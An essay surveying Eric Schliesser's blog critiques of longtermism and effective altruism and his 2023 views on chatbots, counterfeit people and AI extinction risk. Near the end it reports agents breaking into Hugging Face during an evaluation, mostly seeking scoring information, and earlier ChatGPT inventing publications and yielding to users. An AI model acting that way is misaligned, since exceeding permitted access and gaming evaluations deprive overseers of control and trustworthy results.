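Schliesser directly claims that MacAskill gets the history of population ethics wrong. He doesn't conclude that its past practice by eugenicists makes it false, a mistake usually called the genetic fallacy. He comes close to that issue only in a joke, that people in the age of eugenics invented the "naturalistic" fallacy to avoid "tainting doctrines with their sordid origins".

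Schliesser does, however, use the history as a warning. He writes that population ethics creates "an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices", so it unsurprisingly keeps getting entangled in eugenics and race science. In his view, most population ethicists of the past worried too much about other people's children, such as those of the poor, the Irish or the Jews. Such a track record can give people a reason to be careful about acting on a theory, even though it can't refute the theory.

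A commenter called engels asks whether environmental ethics must then create an unhealthy interest in what people buy. The comparison is fair. Having children affects other people, so a society may reasonably discuss it. The earlier episodes were so bad because of coercion and contempt.

MacAskill's book shows little sign of either. He opposes limiting contraception or banning abortion. He argues for larger families because children grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and have new ideas, and because a sufficiently good life is good for the person who lives it. Schliesser says this still leaves longtermists free to favour parents whose children seem likely to have the right traits, and he suspects MacAskill of being "strategically, even wisely, silent" on the point. This suspicion shouldn't count for much, because nobody can easily disprove a suspicion about what they haven't written.

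A better objection is that longtermism doesn't obviously need population ethics. People might want civilisation to last for the sake of peace, or to end hunger, or because they value the arts and sciences. Schliesser cites Itai Sher, a more sympathetic reader, who noticed that MacAskill allows for values other than wellbeing. If so, MacAskill has tied longtermism to a more disputed theory than it requires. Longtermists would be better off accepting this, since they would no longer have to defend the total view.

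Schliesser also doubts that anyone can calculate the probabilities involved. He quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead. MacAskill answers that "uncertainty cuts both ways", since a disaster may come sooner than people expect. That is a good reason not to ignore a danger, but it doesn't show how to calculate its probability.

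### FTX and the lack of post-mortems

Schliesser had already made a broader and much angrier argument from track records just after FTX collapsed. In *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism*, Schliesser (2022) finds it peculiar that utilitarians, who judge acts and policies by how much wellbeing they produce, rarely examine the harm their own theory has done. He says that when a policy goes wrong, they blame misguided practitioners, false beliefs or the wrong sort of utilitarianism, and don't ask whether something in utilitarian thinking itself makes people dangerous when they put it into practice.

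Schliesser's best example of what they should do is a 2007 paper on eugenics by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, which concludes that ethicists must also study how well institutions produce and spread the beliefs that moral judgements depend on. The most serious response Schliesser found was basically that this time is different, because "liberal" eugenics leaves such choices to parents and involves no coercion.

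A commenter, MisterMr, points out that we know eugenics and imperialism were disasters because they made so many people miserable, and concludes, "utilitarianism wins again!" He has a point, but a utilitarian can also accept Schliesser's main argument, because wellbeing could be the right standard for judging actions even if trying to calculate it makes people overconfident.

Schliesser doesn't blame utilitarianism for the fraud at FTX, and he says MacAskill was right to be outraged on behalf of the victims. But he thinks MacAskill's Twitter thread treated the affair as a failure of Sam Bankman-Fried's integrity and left out MacAskill's own part in it. MacAskill had encouraged the young Bankman-Fried to earn to give. Schliesser also thinks Bankman-Fried's associates should have been alarmed when, in April 2022, he publicly described his business in terms that reminded commentators of a Ponzi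 scheme.

Schliesser goes too far when he hints that MacAskill's anger might not be sincere, on the grounds that utilitarians have discussed whether it can be right to deceive the public. No utilitarian could ever rebut that suspicion. In the same post he calls himself "a fan of effective altruism, albeit a critic of long-termism", and two weeks later he praises the movement's other work and adds that no cynicism about it is warranted.

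### Conscience and hostility

Part 5 of the series followed Part 4 within days, before Schliesser paused in mid-January 2023, but its subject is uncertain. Crooked Timber's *Effective altruism* archive has Parts 1 to 4 and one more of his posts, which discusses *The Great Endarkenment*, in which Elijah Millgram argues that the division of intellectual labour should change how philosophers work. That post is probably a separate piece, because Crooked Timber (2023) published it on 15 February, after the pause.

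Schliesser returned to MacAskill in March to explain why longtermism makes people so angry. He began with Chandran Kukathas's claim, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), that people have a basic interest in not being forced to embrace or become implicated in ends they find repugnant. This is more modest than the interest in choosing how to live that many liberals consider basic. Kukathas says that having to act against conscience is the worst fate a person can suffer. Schliesser mentions being framed for murder as another candidate, but he needs only the weaker claim that having to act against conscience is very bad and makes people indignant.

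Longtermists say they act for humanity as a whole, so everyone is in some sense part of their project. Many people will find some of its ends repugnant, and Schliesser gives MacAskill's views on human enhancement as a likely example. People also resent feeling unseen, and the living seem to be overlooked in a theory where they are a tiny fraction of all who matter. Hostility is therefore predictable, and Schliesser warns, citing Machiavelli and Spinoza, that it leads to political resistance "and worse". He finds it odd that, as far as he can tell, the word "conscience" never appears in MacAskill's book, given that Lay's attack on slave-keepers appealed to conscience.

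The step from advocacy to being implicated is weak. MacAskill doesn't make anyone act against their conscience by writing a book, and most governments already spend taxes on things that some taxpayers find repugnant. Kukathas's idea fits better as an explanation of what people fear would happen if longtermists came to power.

Even then it explains only part of the hostility, because some critics have objections that don't depend on feeling that anyone has violated their conscience. Alex SL, who wrote the sharpest of the eleven comments under the post, finds lock-in wildly implausible and thinks it narcissistic to believe that one's own time is so special. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, by the philosopher Alice Crary, describes another complaint, that longtermists indulge the fantasies of rich donors and ignore where the money came from.

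Effective altruists can also accept the diagnosis without accepting that the hostility is fair. *Beneficentric Virtue Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that hostility is warranted only towards people who are ill-willed or unreasonable. Its example is an imagined person whose central virtue is impartial benevolence, and who therefore cares more when more people are at stake. Such a person would follow the principles of effective altruism and seems neither ill-willed nor unreasonable. The post doesn't address Schliesser, who concedes that MacAskill means well. But whether other people should let someone act on their behalf doesn't depend only on that person's good will.

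### The shallow pond and politics

Schliesser turned to effective altruism more broadly in 2024, and in particular to the argument that started it. In his 1972 essay, Peter Singer puts the drowning child in a shallow pond and generalises from the case as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
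3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving to aid organisations, and much of what they would give up is trivial by comparison.
4. So they ought to give, and to keep giving until it would cost them something comparably important.

Singer adds that the duty is no weaker when many others could also help.

In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) joined a dispute that began after Bankman-Fried's sentencing. The philosopher Leif Wenar had attacked effective altruism in *Wired*. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, replied that Wenar's main points weren't enough to support the attack. Pettigrew accepted that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective places to donate, also do some harm, and that nobody can be sure of their effects. But he argued that the same is true of most things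 people do, and that critics who offer no workable alternative would abandon those who suffer most.

Schliesser agrees with much of this. He is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm and sees no reason to criticise people who donate through it. He is less sure about the movement as a whole, which he says "went all in on SBF" and seems to have been captured by billionaires' interests. He also thinks Pettigrew overlooked Wenar's point that aid predictably provides careers for aid workers and can distort local power and incentives at the expense of the poor.

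Schliesser's main complaint is about politics. Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond leaves out borders, laws and governments, but rich and poor countries are unequal partly because of the rules that connect them. Nobody asks how the child got into the pond, so past injustice and reparations never come up. Changing rules usually takes collective action, which ought to suit effective altruists because they already think of themselves as a worldwide movement. Yet they have generally not acted together for political change. Schliesser suspects this is because they recruit people who do well under existing arrangements. Bentham's followers, by contrast, campaigned for education, free trade, impartial courts and representative government, and knew they needed power to get them.

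He offers South Korea as evidence that there are alternatives. It was very poor half a century ago and became rich within a generation, and he is fairly confident that foreign charity was not a main cause. He is surely right, but this doesn't tell someone with a thousand dollars how to help another country do the same. Giving a child a bed net to protect against malaria achieves much less, but does so much more reliably.

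The objection also does not refute Singer's argument. His second premise is that people should prevent bad things, so if political reform prevents more of them than charity does, people should work for reform. Schliesser has found a fault in how effective altruists usually apply the premise. Crary finds the fault in the philosophy itself, saying that longtermism inherits from effective altruism an "uncritical attitude toward existing political and economic institutions".

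The comments on the post show how hard it is to name a better policy. Schliesser had cited Wenar's proposal that rich countries stop buying resources that rulers have in effect stolen from their people. Chris Armstrong, who has published a critique of the proposal, replied that it resembles economic sanctions, which often hurt the poorest, and that Wenar ignores the evidence. Schliesser agreed that, judged by its consequences, the proposal "is not very helpful". Other readers complained that he had followed Pettigrew in misreading Wenar. They said Wenar wanted to shift power to local people, and wasn't recommending that individuals go and help a village themselves. Schliesser stood by his reading, arguing that one person's heroic efforts in a faraway place aren't collective action.

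Neither MacAskill nor any other leading effective altruist appears to have replied to Schliesser directly. He seems to have moved on to other subjects, since his Crooked Timber posts between February and October 2025 are mostly about American politics and universities.

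## What does Schliesser say about chatbots and AI risk?

Schliesser set out his views on AI in three Crooked Timber posts from January, March and June 2023. The posts are about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. He wrote mostly about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022, and about how people respond to a machine that writes well. None of his 2025 posts on Crooked Timber is about AI, so this section describes his views in 2023, which may have changed since.

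### Essays without understanding

In *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education*, Schliesser (2023) describes asking ChatGPT who was president in 2022. ChatGPT answered that its training data ended in 2021, so it couldn't provide information about "events that have not yet occurred", although it was already 2023. When he pressed the point, ChatGPT apologised and described its limits correctly.

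He then tried ChatGPT on syllabi and student essays. It produced what he calls a lovely short essay on why Ibn Tufayl, a medieval Andalusian philosopher, tells two creation stories in *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*. It also made up publications, including some it attributed to Schliesser. He concluded that it was a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, with no concern for the truth. This didn't surprise him much, because a model can predict well and still be false. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets well even though it put the Earth at the centre.

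Schliesser says he wasn't the first to apply Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT, and doing so later became popular. "ChatGPT is bullshit", a paper by philosophers at the University of Glasgow, had more than 400,000 reads in its first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* (2024).

Schliesser's main conclusion was about universities. American colleagues were saying that ChatGPT could write an undergraduate paper worth a B-. If so, he argued, many students must be passing courses by writing fluent paragraphs that show no understanding, perhaps because an expensive private school taught them how. He thinks future politicians and executives notice this in their introductory courses and wrongly infer that the humanities have no real expertise to offer at any level. In his view, this partly explains why the humanities have so few influential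 supporters. He includes his own teaching in the criticism, since a smart student once admitted passing his weekly quizzes without doing the reading.

ChatGPT's B- shows that the grade doesn't guarantee understanding, but it is weak evidence of how many students lack it. A calculator can pass an arithmetic test, though most children who pass can add. The claim that easy courses lead to political contempt is even more speculative, and Schliesser allows that this may be the least important cause. A commenter called TM suggests instead that some professors gave everybody an A or a B because they had set difficult assignments and had no time to mark them properly.

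In October 2022 Schliesser had given a much longer history, in which the humanities decline as texts, above all the Bible, lose their cultural authority. The two arguments fit together, because people who no longer expect an old text to settle anything important have less reason to care whether a student has understood one, and a weak course can then go on for years before anyone complains. The earlier argument also explains why the humanities once had so much prestige, which grading can't explain.

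Lisa Herzog's *The text is not the product* (Crooked Timber, 2026) argues that a good text expresses a person's willingness to stand by the words because something matters to them, and that a machine's essay lacks this because a machine can't care about anything. This is a reason to value a student's own essay even if ChatGPT's is better. But it doesn't help a teacher tell which is which, and plenty of students don't care about their essays either.

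An early model made the errors Schliesser found. Current systems can look up the date and check whether a publication exists. On the day of his post, a commenter called Jonathan predicted software that would take in the assigned readings, draft a thesis with supporting evidence and check that its citations were real. Students can now get all of this from an ordinary chatbot. Schliesser's colleagues had also said that ChatGPT couldn't yet handle technical material. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. In *The human voice*, Sloan (2026) admired how clearly human Alpöge's note was and complained that the AI companies' own publications were too smooth.

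Philosophers' discussion of AI has accordingly shifted from undergraduate essays to their own work. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), Dan Kaufman complains about colleagues who embrace AI in their research. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents Eric Schwitzgebel's case against papers that an AI writes and a human merely approves. One reader disputes Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think "differently and better" than LLMs, a claim that hardly anyone would have needed to defend in January 2023.

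### Hume's delirium

By March 2023 Schliesser no longer liked the word "bullshitter" for ChatGPT, because its fabrications did serve its makers' purpose of providing helpful answers. Schliesser (2023), in *On Large Language Models’ Delirium (with Hume and Foucault)*, proposes treating it as always on the verge of delirium.

Schliesser takes the word from David Hume, who reasoned about the weaknesses of human reason until no opinion seemed more likely to him than any other. Hume's reasoning was working properly when it led him there, and he recovered by doing something else, such as playing backgammon. Schliesser adds a definition of madness from the *Encyclopédie*, the eighteenth-century French reference work, in which a mad person confidently departs from reason while firmly believing that he is following it. Schliesser argues that ChatGPT likewise follows its probabilities wherever they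 lead and can't recognise when they have taken it away from reality. He makes no claim about whether it has feelings or awareness.

The best example is in the comments. Kenny Easwaran had asked ChatGPT for the factors of 437, and it gave 3 and 146, whose product is 438. It said 437 wasn't divisible by 19 or by 23, but then multiplied 19 by 23 and got 437. When asked about the contradiction, it said 437 wasn't divisible by either number alone, only by both together.

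Schliesser's own evidence is weaker, because some of it consists of what ChatGPT wrote about itself after he prompted it several times. A commenter called Anders noticed that ChatGPT tended to end up agreeing with the user. ChatGPT also wrote that it continually learned from new information, but another commenter, Bill Benzon, explained that the underlying model was fixed once training ended.

Delirium is still the more useful diagnosis, because it suggests a remedy. If the model goes wrong because nothing outside it corrects it, its developers can connect it to something that does. A program either runs or fails, and software can check every step of a formal proof, which is partly why AI has improved so quickly in programming and mathematics. Nobody has a similar test for an interpretation of Hume. Schliesser thought ChatGPT portrayed Hume as a kind of extreme empiricist that was once fashionable,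 and it took a historian of philosophy to notice. He expected such errors to become harder to spot as performance improved, even for the developers, who aren't experts in most of the subjects people ask about.

### Counterfeit people

The third post responds to Daniel Dennett, Schliesser's former teacher, who warned in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that companies were making "counterfeit people", AI systems that can pass for human online. He compared this to counterfeiting money, which governments have punished severely because it undermines trust. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted watermarks that identify AI output, "horrific penalties" for removing them, and liability for companies whose products people misuse.

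The warning rests on Dennett's best-known idea, the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as having beliefs and aims in order to predict it. You could try to predict a chess computer's next move by studying its program, but it is far easier to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, points out that the stance is a method in science and also an everyday habit. He reconstructs Dennett's argument roughly as follows:

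1. Companies make systems that talk like people, because they expect to profit from them.
2. Almost everyone, experts included, automatically treats anything that talks sensibly as having beliefs and aims.
3. In ordinary life people also tend to regard such a thing as a person, and so to trust it.
4. Whoever controls the systems can then hold people's attention and exploit their fears, while people lose the ability to tell whom to trust.
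5. Citizens who are confused in this way can't give informed consent to their government, and they end up accepting their own loss of freedom.

Schliesser calls this a partial "road to serfdom" thesis, after Friedrich Hayek's 1944 book. In such a thesis, decision-makers bring about a loss of political and economic freedom that they didn't intend but the right kind of observer could foresee. He expects it to take longer than a year or two but less than a lifetime.

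On the third step, Schliesser insists that a thing may be an intentional system without being a person, as the chess computer shows. The habit also has limits, since people have often treated other people as mere instruments. He therefore takes Dennett's real target to be systems that companies design so that users will treat them as persons. A Daily Nous reader asked what is counterfeit about such a system if treating it as real is useful. On this reading, Dennett can answer that it may really be an intentional system, but its personhood is fake.

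People can also talk to a chatbot without being fooled. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that users engage in a kind of make-believe, in which the chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within the fiction. That seems right about many people who know they are talking to a chatbot. But make-believe doesn't protect someone who thinks a human wrote the message, which is the case that worried Dennett most.

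### Is Dennett too alarmed?

Schliesser takes the danger seriously but thinks Dennett exaggerates it. He doubts that counterfeit money did society much harm. It mainly threatened the ruler, who wanted to control the currency in which he paid salaries and collected taxes. Forged money sometimes helped trade when coins were scarce. Parliaments later abolished the death penalty for counterfeiting, and he suspects they realised that a large, pluralist society could cope with some forgery.

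The economics blogger Tim Worstall replied in the comments that there were two crimes: striking proper gold coins without permission, which cost the king his fee, and passing off base metal as gold, which destroyed confidence in money. Schliesser conceded the point. The distinction weakens his argument, because a chatbot posing as a human is much more like base metal passed off as gold.

His better reasons for calm are that societies already use passwords, identity cards and laws against fraud, and that many important things, such as weddings and votes in parliament, still happen in person. He also rejects Dennett's premise that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, which he considers probably impossible in a large society with specialised sciences. Parties, the press, interest groups, academics and civil servants make up, imperfectly, for what voters don't know. This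 persuasively describes how democracies have worked, but those institutions also have to tell real people from fake ones, and several do much of their work online.

Schliesser's most original point is that efforts to stop counterfeit people could themselves take away people's freedom. Governments afraid of counterfeit people might demand proof of identity everywhere and build a surveillance society. That would complete the road to serfdom, because in the full version of that argument each attempt to prevent a bad result helps to lock in a worse one. He wants legislators to take expert testimony early and to weigh this danger against the immediate danger from companies. Dennett's horrific penalties look risky by that standard, although a watermark identifies the machine and needn't reveal anything about its user.

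A propaganda office could invent several journalists and have a chatbot write their articles. If editors published the articles without meeting the supposed writers, the journalists would be counterfeit people in almost exactly Dennett's sense, and they would have got past one of the institutions Schliesser relies on. But humans would still be running the campaign, and publication alone wouldn't show that the articles had changed anyone's mind. Alex SL, another commenter on the post, doubted that AI does more than make fraud slightly more efficient, since human swindlers already deceive lonely people on dating apps.

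Meeting people face to face is only a partial safeguard. A commenter called LFC pointed out that a counterfeit person can join an online debate but can't turn up for a date or a school board meeting. Another, Paul Davis, replied that school boards had moved to Zoom during the pandemic and that some people wanted to keep the online option. Even a meeting in person wouldn't expose the imagined propaganda office if it hired real people who didn't know whom they were working for. Confirming that somebody is human therefore still leaves the older question of who is paying them.

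### Is extinction from AI far-fetched?

Schliesser's best-known sentence on AI risk is an aside in the Dennett post, in a paragraph he tells hurried readers to skip. He complains that Dennett's warning got less attention than the idea that AGI will cause human extinction. He calls that idea "a lot more far-fetched" than Dennett's, but scarier, much better funded and supported by "powerful (rent-seeking) interests". Economists use "rent-seeking" to mean making money by influencing the rules instead of producing something people want.

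Schliesser doesn't name the interests. The usual suspicion is that AI companies gain from talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and because strict licensing rules would keep out smaller competitors. But a government that believed the warnings might also stop them from building those products. Funding may well explain why one danger gets more attention than another, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

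Schliesser offers only one short argument about whether claims of AI risk are true, in the delirium post. He saw no risk of LLMs turning into AGI as long as their only contact with reality was through people's prompts. He left open what might happen if someone put a successor to ChatGPT into robots that had to survive "in the wild". A commenter called DK2 replied within hours that OpenAI was already giving ChatGPT plugins to connect it with the outside world.

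By 2026 developers routinely let AI agents browse the web, write programs and run them, so Schliesser's condition for safety no longer holds. Some agents have gone well beyond their instructions. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a case from July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Such incidents show that agents can act together against outside computers in ways their developers neither wanted nor prevented, but not that an AI system could kill everyone or that any of these agents was trying to. METR found that the agents were mostly after information about how the evaluation was scored. To cause extinction, AI systems would need much greater abilities, and people would have to fail to stop them in time.

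Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a more recent case for scepticism in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that people shouldn't think of large models primarily as intelligent agents, and compare the models to earlier inventions, such as writing and pictures, that let people use information others have gathered. Their view is close in spirit to Schliesser's posts, which are mostly about how LLMs affect universities and public life. But a model can be a social technology and still do damage as an agent once somebody gives it a task and access to a computer.

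Schliesser ends the Dennett post by suggesting that some "Oxford transhumanists" and their financial backers may be betting on a different future, in which society treats all intentional systems as persons, even if a successor civilisation then replaces humanity. He adds that modern longtermism seems committed to inferring personhood or moral worth from the intentional stance. He cites no longtermist who makes this inference, and longtermism does not require it. Someone can care about the far future and think that only conscious beings matter. On that view, being able to predict a machine's behaviour by treating it as an agent would not establish whether it has moral worth.
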